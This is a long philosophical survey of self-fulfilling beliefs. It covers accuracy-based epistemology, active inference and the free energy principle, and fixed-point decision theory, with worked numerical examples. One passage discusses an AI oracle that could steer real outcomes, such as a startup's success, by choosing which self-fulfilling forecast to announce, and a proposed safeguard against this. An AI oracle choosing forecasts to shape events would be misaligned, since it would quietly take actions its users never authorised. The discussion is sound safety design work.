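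Carr's view fits the fixed-point requirement in the handstand case, but she doesn't treat a fixed point as a sign that the evidence supports that credence. Suppose your chance of success will be 0.5 higher or lower than your credence, unless your credence is 0.79, in which case your chance will also be 0.79. Carr denies that this is any reason to think your evidence supports 0.79, and that seems right. Still, with any other credence, you would know you were wrong by exactly 0.5. A fixed point is the only credence you can have without being able to see that it is mistaken, and this may be all we should take the requirement to mean.

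Even that requires you to know your own credence. Konek and Levinstein assume that their agents know theirs. Carr argues that rational people can be unsure of their own credences, because psychology is an empirical subject and introspection can mislead. Alice could have credence 0.25 without realising it, and then she could not work out that her chance was 0.75.

### When there is no fixed point

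If the chance changes smoothly with the credence, there is at least one fixed point, where the credence equals the chance. This is because the chance can't be below 0 when the credence is 0 or above 1 when the credence is 1, so the two must be equal at some credence from 0 to 1. If the chance jumps suddenly, there may be no fixed point. In a variation by Konek and Levinstein, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to if it is 0.5 or more. If her credence is below 0.5, she should prefer a credence of 1, and if it is 0.5 or more, she should prefer a credence of 0.

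Konek and Levinstein conclude that Alice is irrational whatever she believes. They defend this by pointing out that practical choices can go wrong in the same way. For example, two buttons might pay money into a woman's bank account, in amounts that depend on which button she prefers. The one she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whether she prefers one button or is indifferent, her attitude doesn't fit the payments. They think the situation is at fault, not the standard of rationality.

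Michael Caie draws a different lesson from such cases, which Carr explains with a second handstand example. In this one, you will succeed if and only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. The most accurate coherent credences are 0.5 for success and 0.5 for failure. With these you succeed, and the two inaccuracy scores add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you instead have credence 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, you still succeed, but the total is only 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. Caie argues that rationality can therefore require incoherent credences.

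This proposal gives up the fixed-point requirement as well as coherence, since you would know that you will succeed but have credence 0.5 that you will. It also makes you easy to exploit. By those credences, it would be fair to sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if you succeed, and to give away a ticket that pays £1 if you fail. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so you would be sure to lose 50p.

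James Joyce replied to Caie with a comparison to Newcomb's problem. Before the demon predicts her choice, a causal decision theorist should swallow a pill that will make her take only the blue box, even though she can still regard taking one box later as irrational. Similarly, incoherent credences might be worth acquiring even though they are irrational to have. Carr finds this plausible for the second handstand but not for the first, where the only thing wrong with being certain of success is that the agent ignored her evidence to become certain.

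### Ordinary cases

Defenders of the causal version can dismiss Emily's garden as too strange to test a theory. Richard Pettigrew suggests that people judge such cases by checking whether a belief fits the evidence. This rule of thumb is easy to use and almost always leads to accurate beliefs, so it isn't surprising that our intuitions follow it even in the rare cases where it fails.

Marxen answers that these cases aren't rare. In one of his examples, Ross is deciding where he and Rachel will eat tonight. He is seldom in the mood for burgers, so his evidence supports a low credence that they will go to Bob's Burgers. But the wait there is so long that if he were sure they were going, he would order at once, and then they would go. Suppose that his chance of going is 0.1 unless he is certain, and 1 if he is. The expected inaccuracy of a credence of 0.1 is

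0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

and the expected inaccuracy of certainty is 0. Any theory that scores a credence on the condition that the agent adopts it therefore tells Ross to be certain that they are going to Bob's Burgers, which is absurd. Marxen lists many similar cases, including a teacher who would miss class if she were sure she was going to miss it, because she would email her students to cancel. A mistaken certainty of this kind would also spread to related beliefs, such as what Ross will eat and how much it will cost.

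Joyce also blocks Emily's bribe with a version of ratifiability. He allows one set of credences to disqualify another only if it is more accurate and would still look best once the agent had adopted it. Emily's denial fails this test because, once the ten children are sure to come out, she would do better by also believing in the child she sees. The climber's certainty fails too, because if he were certain, his chance would be only 0.9. But Ross's certainty passes, since if he is certain, they will go. So even under Joyce's restriction, Ross's certainty disqualifies his sensible credence of 0.1.

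Both 0.1 and 1 are fixed points for Ross, so the fixed-point requirement can't explain why he should have one credence rather than the other. Konek and Levinstein's test also can't explain this. It doesn't require him to become certain, but he wouldn't be irrational by that test if he did. To rule out certainty, we have to ask what his evidence supported before he formed his credence, as Carr does.

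Another of Marxen's examples shows that timing matters too. Sony is about to take a mathematics course that will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation and badly if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes so confident that the course will go badly that he can't face the work. In the past, he has given in to this pessimism half the time. Marxen says that Sony's credence that the course will go badly should be 0.5, and that conditional theories wrongly favor near-certainty because it would bring about the bad result.

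Only the credence Sony has when he starts preparing has to be a fixed point, because that is the one that affects how the course goes. His present credence of 0.5 that the course will go badly wouldn't be a fixed point if he still had it then. He wouldn't be highly pessimistic, so he would do the work and the course would probably go well. But 0.5 is reasonable now, because his present credence is partly a forecast of what he will believe later. If he ends up pessimistic, he should be nearly certain that the course will go badly, and if he doesn't, he should be nearly certain that it won't. Each is equally likely, so by Reflection his credence now should be about 0.5.

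## Do perceiving and acting serve the same aim?

Konek and Levinstein judge beliefs by their accuracy and acts by whether they satisfy the agent's desires. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, seems to need only one standard for both. On this theory, an agent constantly predicts its sensations, and both perceiving and acting reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses. If that is right, a student who lowers her credence in passing and a student who opens her books are doing the same kind of thing.

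### Two ways to reduce a mismatch

The agent's predictions come from a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world cause sensations. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) gives the example of a simple animal that has to judge the size of a food item from the light the item reflects. The animal's model covers how large food items usually are and how much light an item of a given size reflects. If the light is dimmer than the model predicts, the item is probably smaller than usual.

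Bayes' rule would give the animal an exact probability for every size, but the calculation adds up all the possible causes of the light, and this soon becomes unmanageable when there are many unknowns. The animal can instead look for a good approximation by making a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

free energy = surprise + error of approximation

"Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of a sensation's probability under the model, so improbable sensations have high surprise. The error of approximation measures how far the agent's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give.

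As long as the model stays the same, revising the belief can reduce only the approximation error, because the sensation has already happened. But the agent can get a different, less surprising sensation by acting. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) therefore describe perception and action as two ways of minimising the same quantity.

### The temperature example

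Free energy has a simple form if the agent has a single best estimate and all its uncertainty follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve:

F = (s − μ)²/2σₛ² + (μ − η)²/2σₚ²

For an agent estimating her own body temperature, the symbols mean the following:

- s is the temperature she senses
- μ is the temperature she believes she has
- η is the temperature she expected beforehand
- σₛ² is the variance of the sensation, or how noisy it is
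- σₚ² is the variance of her prior expectation, or how far she expects her temperature to stray from η

The first term is the mismatch between sensation and belief, and the second is the mismatch between belief and prior expectation. Each mismatch is weighted by its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance, so a smaller variance makes a mismatch count for more. Bogacz's version of F has the opposite sign and includes the logarithms of the variances, but neither difference changes the best belief while the variances are fixed.

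Suppose she expects 37 degrees and senses 35, and both variances are 1. If she goes on believing 37, F is 2. Her best revision is to 36, halfway between the two:

F = (35 − 36)²/2 + (36 − 37)²/2 = 1

No other belief gives a lower F. The remaining 1 is the surprise of sensing 35, leaving out a constant. She can remove it only by changing what she senses, for example by putting on a coat. Once she is warm enough to sense 37, she can believe 37, and F is 0.

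Now suppose her prior expectation has a variance of only 0.1, making it ten times as precise as the sensation. Her best belief is then (1 × 35 + 10 × 37) / 11, or about 36.8.

| | Both variances 1 | Prior variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| F if she still believes 37 | 2 | 2 |
| Best revised belief | 36 | about 36.8 |
| F after revising | 1 | about 1.8 |
| F after warming up to 37 | 0 | 0 |

With the looser expectation, revising her belief removes half of the free energy. With the tighter one, it removes only about a tenth, so she has more to gain by acting.

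These figures don't determine what she will do, because acting brings F to 0 in both columns and the formula leaves out the effort of finding a coat. The formula also includes only one sensation, temperature. If her only source of information were a thermometer, she could bring F to 0 by holding it against a lamp. A richer model would include other sensations, such as shivering, that warming the thermometer wouldn't change.

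### Starting a movement

Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, asks what decides whether an agent revises a prediction or acts to fulfil it. Suppose your arm is hanging at your side and you predict the sensations of a raised arm. You could raise it, or notice that it isn't raised and correct the prediction. Doing both at the same point in the nervous system would create a new mismatch, because your arm would go up just as you stopped predicting that it would.

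The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested that the predictions behind actions are conditional, such as "if I raised my arm, I would feel this". Vance replies that raising your arm doesn't make this prediction true. It can be true while your arm is still hanging down, in which case there is no mismatch for the movement to remove.

The usual answer is that whether the brain revises a prediction or acts to fulfil it depends on precision, which sets how much weight the brain gives its sensations. On this account, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensations match. At first, though, you clearly sense that your arm is still. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that you can start moving only if you temporarily give these sensations less weight, because otherwise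 the brain would correct the prediction before the arm moved.

The simple formula captures only part of this. If the variance of the sensed temperature rises from 1 to 10 while the prior variance stays at 1, the agent's best belief rises from 36 to about 36.8, but F after revising falls from 1 to about 0.18. She now has hardly any reason to warm up, because she no longer trusts the sensation that she is cold. The theory can explain movement only if present sensations have less effect on belief while the reflexes stay as strong. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (2013) accordingly applies the reduction to the effect of bodily prediction errors on the agent's expectations.

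There is good evidence that people give less weight to sensations while they move. In the force-matching task, participants feel a force and try to reproduce it, either by pressing directly on themselves or by operating a robot that presses on them. They press harder when they do it directly, which suggests that a force feels weaker when they apply it directly. People with schizophrenia show less of this effect and so match the force more accurately. Brown and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation by reducing the precision of sensations during movement. Without this reduction, the effect disappeared and the simulated agent wrongly inferred that something else was pushing against it.

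An older explanation is that people cancel out the sensations they can predict from their own motor commands. But touches that an experimenter applies during a movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before it, also feel weaker, and nobody could predict those from a motor command. This favours Brown and colleagues' explanation over the older one, but it doesn't establish that predictions cause movements, since the nervous system might weaken sensations during movement for some other reason.

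Vance doubts that perceiving and acting serve the same aim. People use feedback from a moving limb to correct its movement along the way, so the same neurons would have to switch rapidly between predicting where the arm should be and predicting where it is. It isn't clear how they would keep track of the goal.

Vance's other evidence comes from patients who have lost all feedback from their muscles. According to active inference, cells in the spinal cord send the muscles the difference between predicted and actual feedback. Without feedback, this signal should be badly wrong however fast the patient moves. But one such patient, reaching with his eyes closed, was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast and much less accurate at a slow or natural speed. Vance proposes that the brain sends ordinary motor commands, which prevent prediction errors instead of creating errors for reflexes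 to remove. On this view, perception and action could still share the aim of keeping errors low, but a command to move would not be a prediction.

### From optimistic predictions to preferences

In the temperature example, 37 degrees is both what the agent expects and what is good for her. The older version of active inference relies on this double role. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version optimistic because the agent predicts that she will be warm, fed and safe, and then acts to make these predictions come true. Parr and Friston say that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients unless we believed that we would end up eating dinner.

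That seems too strong. A host may shop for a dinner he thinks his guests will probably cancel, just as Harsanyi's voter has reason to vote for a measure she expects to fail.

The newer version, which dates from 2015, gives the agent a separate probability distribution that represents its preferences. The more it prefers an outcome, the more probability this distribution assigns to it. The agent then compares its policies, or possible courses of action, by their expected free energy, G. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, give a common formula, which in words is

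G = −(expected information gain) − (expected logarithm of preference)

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest G. Information gain is how much it expects to learn about hidden states of the world.

Suppose someone is spending a night in a cold cabin. Her preference distribution gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold, and she can try one of three heaters. The old stove lights half the time at random, and the good stove lights 80 percent of the time at random. The electric heater either always works or never works, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Using natural logarithms, the preference part of G for the old stove is

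−(0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1) = 1.20

She learns nothing by trying either stove, since she already knows how reliable they are. Trying the electric heater tells her whether it works, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69.

| | Chance of warmth | Preference part | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stove | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Good stove | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Electric heater | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

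She should choose the electric heater, although the good stove is much more likely to keep her warm. If she preferred warmth more strongly, with 0.99 for warm and 0.01 for cold, she would choose the good stove.

Good's agent, by contrast, values evidence only if it can improve her later choices. If this is her last night in the cabin and she will never use the heater again, she should choose the good stove even if she only slightly prefers being warm. The active inference agent values information even if she can never use it.

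Curiosity is more useful to an agent that lives long enough to benefit from it. Hodson and colleagues tested this with simulated foragers on a 10 × 10 grid where the location of food and other resources changed with the seasons. Their new agent considers how future observations would improve its model. In early trials it survived 8.2 percent longer on average than an existing active inference agent, and 35 percent longer than one using Bayesian reinforcement learning, a method of learning which actions bring rewards. They also note that researchers define expected free energy in several ways that aren't all equivalent.

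### Deriving one criterion for both

The derivation of expected free energy is also in dispute. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2026) tries to derive a single criterion for perception and action without using expected free energy. Kenny treats future observations as hidden facts, like the present states of the world that an agent can't see directly. The agent's only task is then to find a manageable set of beliefs about the past and future that is as close as possible to its model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

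This divergence has a part for the past and a part for the future. The part for the past is variational free energy, as in the standard theory. The part for the future is

divergence = G − H

where H is the entropy of the agent's predicted observations, a measure of how uncertain they are. A prediction at even odds has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.50. Because the agent minimises the divergence, subtracting H favours less certain predictions. Kenny sees this as a possible guard against overconfidence but says that only experiments can show whether it is useful.

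The G in this equation differs slightly from the standard one. According to Kenny, the usual derivation relies on two approximations that together imply that observations are independent of hidden states. Observations would then carry no information about those states, so the expected information gain would be zero. Kenny's derivation avoids both approximations, and the agent's divergence cannot rise when it updates its beliefs by the standard method.

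This makes it more plausible that a single criterion can govern perception and action. But the agent still needs goals, and although the derivation explains how it could pursue them, it doesn't explain where they come from. To plan a task, Kenny's agent compares a preference distribution with the states each policy would lead to. In another version, training must give the agent a model in which the preferred states are already the usual ones.

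### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it might do best to sit in a dark, silent room where it can predict every sensation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated this objection. A 2026 review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, replies that surprise always depends on a particular model.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) makes the same reply in more detail. It distinguishes how much a sequence of sensations varies from how improbable the sequence is under the agent's model. Darkness hardly varies, but being shut up in it is improbable under most agents' models. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a bat might. A person in the room will also get hungry, and if she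 predicts a full stomach, she can remove the mismatch only by going out to eat.

This answers the objection as stated but raises the question of what kind of expectation keeps people out of dark rooms. Someone who has spent ten years in a dark cell has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark too. If his expectations were based only on that evidence, daylight would surprise him, and he would have a reason to stay when the door opened. If he leaves at once, some expectation in his model has survived ten years of contrary evidence. Defenders say that natural selection can build in such expectations, including an aversion to dehydration. This explains well where they come from, but an inborn aversion to dehydration sounds more like a desire than a prediction.

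Calling these expectations optimistic does not help either. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which is sympathetic to the theory, points out that an agent who sought out dark rooms would count as optimistic by the same reasoning, since it too would expect to end up in its usual state.

### Are optimistic predictions beliefs?

Enough evidence will correct an ordinary belief, no matter how confident the person is. The person who expected to be at 37 degrees with a variance of 0.1 barely changed her mind after sensing 35. But suppose her temperature stays the same and she keeps getting readings of 35, each with an independent error of variance 1. After ten readings in total, her best estimate is 36, and after ninety it is 35.2.

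An optimistic prediction mustn't adjust to experience like this, or an agent who stayed cold for long enough would come to expect the cold and stop trying to get warm. Learning the variances would make matters worse. Bogacz's animal adjusts its expectations so that the expected size approaches the average size it has inferred and the prior variance approaches the average squared error. An agent who learned about her temperature this way would lower her expectation after a long cold spell, and if her temperature varied a lot, she would also give that expectation less weight.

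The philosopher Colin Klein argues this point using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence can't revise it, the agent will keep drinking after she learns that the water is contaminated. If it can, a long spell without water will count against the prediction, and she will become less inclined to look for water when she most needs it. She could add "unless the water is contaminated", but she would need a similar exception for almost every situation she might meet. A much simpler explanation is that she stops wanting the water and leaves her other beliefs alone.

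Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends the theory, replies that an agent can have many predictions about what it would sense if it acted, and that their precision can change with the situation. When the water is bad, the prediction of drinking becomes less precise and so has less influence on action. Clark accepts that such predictions have some features of beliefs and some of desires. Junker and colleagues answer that something has to raise and lower the precisions to suit the agent's needs. If the agent does this at will, desire is still part of the explanation, though unacknowledged. A defender would have to explain how Bayesian inference alone could adjust the precisions.

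In a related point about the dark room, Vance argues that an unrevisable prediction may work for blood sugar, which has a fairly constant healthy level, but that most goals need frequent revision.

Defenders can also say that "belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution, whether or not evidence ought to correct it. A stubborn prediction is then a belief by definition. But this makes the claim that beliefs alone can explain action much less surprising, since anything we would ordinarily call a desire could count as a belief if it were expressed as probabilities.

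### Has desire been explained or renamed?

The newer version avoids Klein's problem by keeping preferences separate from expectations. Junker and colleagues conclude that this reintroduces desires, now called preferences. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it explores. It comes to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its beliefs change with the evidence, while its preferences stay the same and guide its choices, which is how beliefs and desires normally work.

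The cabin example supports them. The guest's preference of 0.9 for warmth works as a measure of value rather than a forecast, since she thinks the old stove has only an even chance of lighting. Only the logarithm of the preference enters the calculation, and on that scale warmth is better than cold by ln 9, or about 2.2. A decision theorist could call this a difference in utility without changing anything else. Hodson and colleagues likewise report that, without its drive to explore, active inference agrees with Bayesian reinforcement learning, which is explicitly about rewards.

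Friston and his co-authors resist this reading. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describe a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Parr and Friston's earlier paper shows how a preference could literally be such a belief. It compares two versions of the theory. In one, preferences affect only the agent's beliefs about which policy it will follow. In the other, they are part of its model of the future and shift its forecasts towards the outcomes it prefers. The agent's final beliefs about its policies have the same form in both.

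In the second version, preferences really are predictions, but the agent forecasts more of what it wants than its evidence supports, which is wishful thinking by ordinary standards. Parr and Friston accept that the beliefs behind adaptive behaviour may be false, and their formula penalises policies that require a large distortion of the forecast. Someone who wanted to know how likely she was to get dinner would still do better with the undistorted forecast.

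Another way to turn preferences into beliefs is to have the agent learn both by the same rule. Noor Sajid and colleagues built such an agent in 2021, and it comes to prefer whatever it encounters most often. In their simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a diner who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night. The diner can never tire of spaghetti, or dislike a dish after one bite. The rule does reduce wanting to expecting, but it explains wanting poorly.

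Some defenders appeal instead to the free energy principle, Friston's more general claim that anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to minimise free energy. They infer that goals and rewards don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that this inference depends on how one reads the principle. If it only means that we can describe any lasting system as if it minimised free energy, we can describe a creature with desires that way too.

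The newer theory therefore uses a common measure for perception and action, but it does not show that desires are beliefs. Experimenters can test its more distinctive claim, that agents weigh information against preferred outcomes on a single scale. Hodson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people repeatedly chose among three options with uncertain rewards. Active inference and reinforcement learning models of equal complexity predicted the choices about equally well, but a statistical comparison consistently favoured active inference.

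## Can an action be defined as a belief that comes true?

Active inference is an attempt to explain both acting and wanting as kinds of prediction, and it works better for acting. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) is an attempt to do this for acting alone. The agent keeps her ordinary preferences, but her actions are the beliefs that come true because she holds them. Scott Garrabrant, one of the creators of logical induction, had the central idea, and Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and several others helped to develop it.

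### Choosing among fixed points

Most decision theories take the agent's credences as given and use them to determine what she should do. Suppose, though, that a pill cures anyone who is sure it will work and nobody else. A patient who is sure of a cure and a patient who is sure of failure will both turn out to be right. Neither has any reason to change her mind, so whether she recovers depends on which belief she happened to start with.

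FixDT begins a step earlier, with a map b that takes each credence the agent might have and gives the credence that would be correct if she had it. Her credence about rain tomorrow doesn't affect the weather, so b might give 0.7 whatever she believes. For Alice, whose boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, b(x) = 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. The full theory applies b to all of an agent's credences together, because a credence about one thing may affect the truth about another.

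The agent must settle on a fixed point, a credence p for which b(p) = p. If there are several, she must choose the one with the highest expected value. *When wishful thinking works* (AlexMennen 2018) gives the example of a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo and that it will cure her if she believes it will. She may as well believe it, since she will then be right and get better. In Greaves's Leap, where every credence is a fixed point, Bob should be certain of clearing the chasm because he wants to survive.

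FixDT allows less wishful thinking than this suggests. The climber whose chance of landing is 0.1 + 0.8x has only one fixed point, 0.5, so he must settle on 0.5 even though certainty would raise his chance to 0.9. AlexMennen argues that he shouldn't just pick whichever credence has the best effects, because if he chooses certainty to make his chance 0.9, he is already reasoning with a credence of 0.9, and his chance will respond to that instead. This argument is convincing if he has to choose his credence by thinking, but it doesn't cover a climber who can take a pill that makes him certain and stops him from reconsidering.

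FixDT also differs from Marxen on why you shouldn't become convinced that you will never use your toothbrush again. Marxen considers the belief irrational because it is improbable beforehand. In FixDT the belief is a valid fixed point, and you should reject it only because throwing away a usable toothbrush is a waste. Marxen's reason doesn't apply there, because the agent has no credences about the matter until she settles on a fixed point.

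### Why the map must be continuous

The sentence "My credence in this sentence is below one half" is true if the agent's credence in it is 0.3, so b(0.3) = 1. If her credence is 0.8, the sentence is false, so b(0.8) = 0. The map jumps from 1 to 0 at a credence of 0.5 and has no fixed point, as in the case of the boss who promotes Alice only if her credence is below 0.5.

FixDT avoids this by allowing only continuous maps, which have no sudden jumps. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees a fixed point, even when b applies to many credences at once. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this use of the theorem to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used it to show that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that this was impossible.

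For the troublesome sentence, the agent can get a fixed point by replacing the jump with a steep slope, but the new map misdescribes the sentence. If b gives 1 up to a credence of 0.49, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51, it has a fixed point at 0.5. At a credence of 0.495, however, b gives only 0.75, although the sentence is true.

Defenders of FixDT reply that b describes how the agent forms her beliefs, not the objective facts, and that nobody knows her own credences with unlimited precision. This reply is reasonable for people, who can't tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501. But if an agent could read its own credences exactly, continuity would restrict what it could believe about itself. AlexMennen mentions that b could instead give the whole range from 0 to 1 at the jump. Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point.

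### Wiring a motor to a credence

An agent who has chosen her credences would normally still have to choose an action, so she would make two decisions instead of the one she makes in other theories. FixDT removes the second decision. Suppose a robot's motor responds directly to the robot's credence that it will run, so that the chance of the motor running equals that credence. Every credence from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point. When running the motor would be useful, the best fixed point is certainty that it will run, so the robot adopts that belief and the motor runs.

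This robot doesn't need a list of available actions. Its motor is a part of the world that responds to its credences, and a muscle or a sympathetic friend could play the same role. The robot deliberates by choosing what to predict, contrary to Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction.

The method gives familiar answers in familiar cases. Suppose the student studies with a chance equal to her credence q that she will. Studying was worth −0.8 to her and not studying 0.8, so the expected value of settling on q is

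q × (−0.8) + (1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 1.6q

This is highest at q = 0, so she becomes certain that she won't study, and doesn't. As AlexMennen points out, when an agent acts as she believes she will, choosing the best fixed point amounts to choosing the best act.

The results can differ if someone else responds to the agent's credences. Suppose Death reads the traveller's mind and waits in whichever city she thinks she is more likely to visit, tossing a coin if she thinks both equally likely. Her chance of going to Aleppo equals her credence p that she will go there. Her chance of survival is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, so her best fixed point is 0.5. If only her final act mattered, she would have no reason to prefer being unpredictable. AlexMennen suggests that this is why randomising can make sense in a game against someone who knows your strategy.

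Heitzig also regards choosing among fixed points as a kind of action, and therefore wants to prevent it in an oracle, an AI system meant only to answer questions. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure correct, although 0.8 is an unstable fixed point. By choosing which figure to announce, the oracle would help determine whether the startup succeeds.

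Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range, determined entirely by a rule, and proves that a suitable range always exists. Under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the chance of success if the oracle gave no answer, and the other is the figure that repeated questioning would eventually reach. If the startup's chance without an answer were 0.6, announcing that figure would lower the chance, announcing the lower figure would lower it again, and so on down to 0.1. The oracle would therefore report the range from 0.1 to 0.6.

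### A false belief that costs nothing

If a designer told the robot which of its credences move which motors, this would in effect give it a list of actions again. FixDT would explain more if the robot could discover for itself what it controls.

Learning here is harder than ordinary calibration. If a forecaster gives events a 90 percent chance and they happen only 80 percent of the time, she should normally lower her forecasts. But if her forecasts affect the events, lowering them to 80 percent might reduce the frequency to 70 percent, or raise it to 100 percent. She also never observes a chance directly, only whether each event happens.

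Suppose the robot's motor responds to its credence x in an S-shaped way, running with chance 3x² − 2x³:

| Credence that the motor will run | Chance that it runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the robot wants the motor to run, so 1 is the best. It considers two hypotheses, the true one in the table and a false one on which the chance is always half the credence. Its map b is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever predicts better.

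If the weights start out equal, then

b(x) = ½ × (3x² − 2x³) + ½ × (x/2)

At a credence of 1 this gives only 0.75, so 1 is no longer a fixed point, and only 0 remains. The robot settles there and the motor stays off, as both hypotheses predict for a credence of 0. Neither hypothesis gains weight, so the same thing happens every day. The false hypothesis has removed the best option without making a false prediction about what the robot observes.

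A smaller initial weight on the false hypothesis would have done no lasting harm. With a weight of 0.1, the combined map still has a fixed point at about 0.94, where the motor actually runs 99 percent of the time. The true hypothesis predicts this rate and the false one predicts 47 percent, so the false one soon loses its weight. With this motor, the robot gets stuck if the false hypothesis starts with more than a fifth of the weight.

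A similar problem affects futarchy, a proposed system of government that would choose policies by letting people bet on their results. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the bet stops the government from adopting the policy, the organisers refund all bets, and the bettor gets his way without losing any money. Caspar Oesterheld has designed decision markets that address this problem, but nobody has yet shown how to combine them with FixDT.

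A commenter on the theory doubted that this problem is special to FixDT. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would bring about utopia, the commenter argued, nobody will ever find that out either. Demski accepted the comparison. But someone who doubts that the handstand would do anything can still try it out of curiosity. The stuck robot can't try running its motor without breaking the fixed-point requirement, because it would first need a positive credence that the motor will run, and by its own map every such credence is mistaken.

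### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If an agent in the motor example starts with a credence of 0.6 and repeatedly replaces it with the chance that it produces, the credence rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and approaches 1. If it starts at 0.4, it approaches 0. So 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points, while 0.5 is repelling, because a credence that starts slightly above or below 0.5 moves further away.

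With different wiring, the motor might run with chance ½ + ½(2x − 1)³. The fixed points are still 0, 0.5 and 1, but now 0.5 is the attracting one. A credence of 0.9 goes to 0.76, then 0.57, then 0.50.

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.95 that the motor will run and is considering the hypothesis that it is certain to run. With the original wiring, a credence of 0.95 makes the motor run about 99 percent of the time. The hypothesis is closer to the truth than the robot's credence, so it gains weight and the robot's credence goes up. With the new wiring, the same credence makes the motor run only 86 percent of the time, so the hypothesis loses weight, even though certainty would have been correct if the robot had reached it.

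Demski concludes that an agent can perhaps learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. This would be a serious limitation, because repelling points can be wonderful and attracting ones terrible, as when a news network's forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The commenter who gave the handstand example also objected that if the agent settles on a repelling fixed point, any hypothesis that denies it is a fixed point will predict wrongly and lose weight. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the agent would reach that point. An agent can also fail to reach an attracting fixed point. With equal weights, the stuck robot never gets near 1, even though 1 is attracting.

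Bouchaud and Farmer's model of an economy, which *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes, shows that learners may not stay at an attracting fixed point for ever. In the model, the chance of an event depends on the average credence of many traders, again through an S-shaped curve. The traders learn from what happens and gradually discount the past. Occasionally one makes an error, or a newcomer with random credences takes a trader's place. Average credence appears to settle at a fixed point, but sudden reversals continue at a rate of roughly

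λ × e^(−A/λ)

where λ is the rate at which traders discount the past and A is a constant. If A is 1, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes reversals about 44,000 times rarer. Traders with long memories could therefore spend ages near one fixed point, with hardly any recent experience to tell them that another exists.

Borrowing from active inference, an engineer could also make good outcomes attracting by building a motor that takes the robot's credences, shifts them towards success, and runs with the resulting chance. Only the best actions would then be fixed points. But the motor would have to work out which outcomes count as success, and the more it did so, the more of the decision it would make itself. Shifting the robot's own credences towards success instead would violate the fixed-point requirement.

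### Learning what one controls

Vanessa Kosoy is less troubled by a restriction to attracting fixed points, and has sketched how an agent that accepts it could learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches, A and B, each of which can be up or down. It controls one of them through its credences, while the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If its credence that the controllable switch will be up is x, the chance that the switch will be up is

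½ + ½ × ∛(2x − 1)

This curve has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 0.5.

Suppose the agent would like both switches to be up, and at first gives equal weight to controlling A and controlling B. For switch A, its map averages the curve with the 0.5 of a fair coin. The highest fixed point of this average is about 0.68, and the same goes for B. If the agent really controls A, then A will be up about 85 percent of the time and B only half the time. This is what the hypothesis that it controls A predicts, so that hypothesis gains weight, and the fixed points move:

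| Weight on controlling A | Credence that A will be up | Chance that A will be up | Credence that B will be up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |

The agent ends up almost certain that A will be up, and this belief causes A to be up. It gives B a 50% chance of being up. It has learned which switch it controls without anyone labelling either switch as an action.

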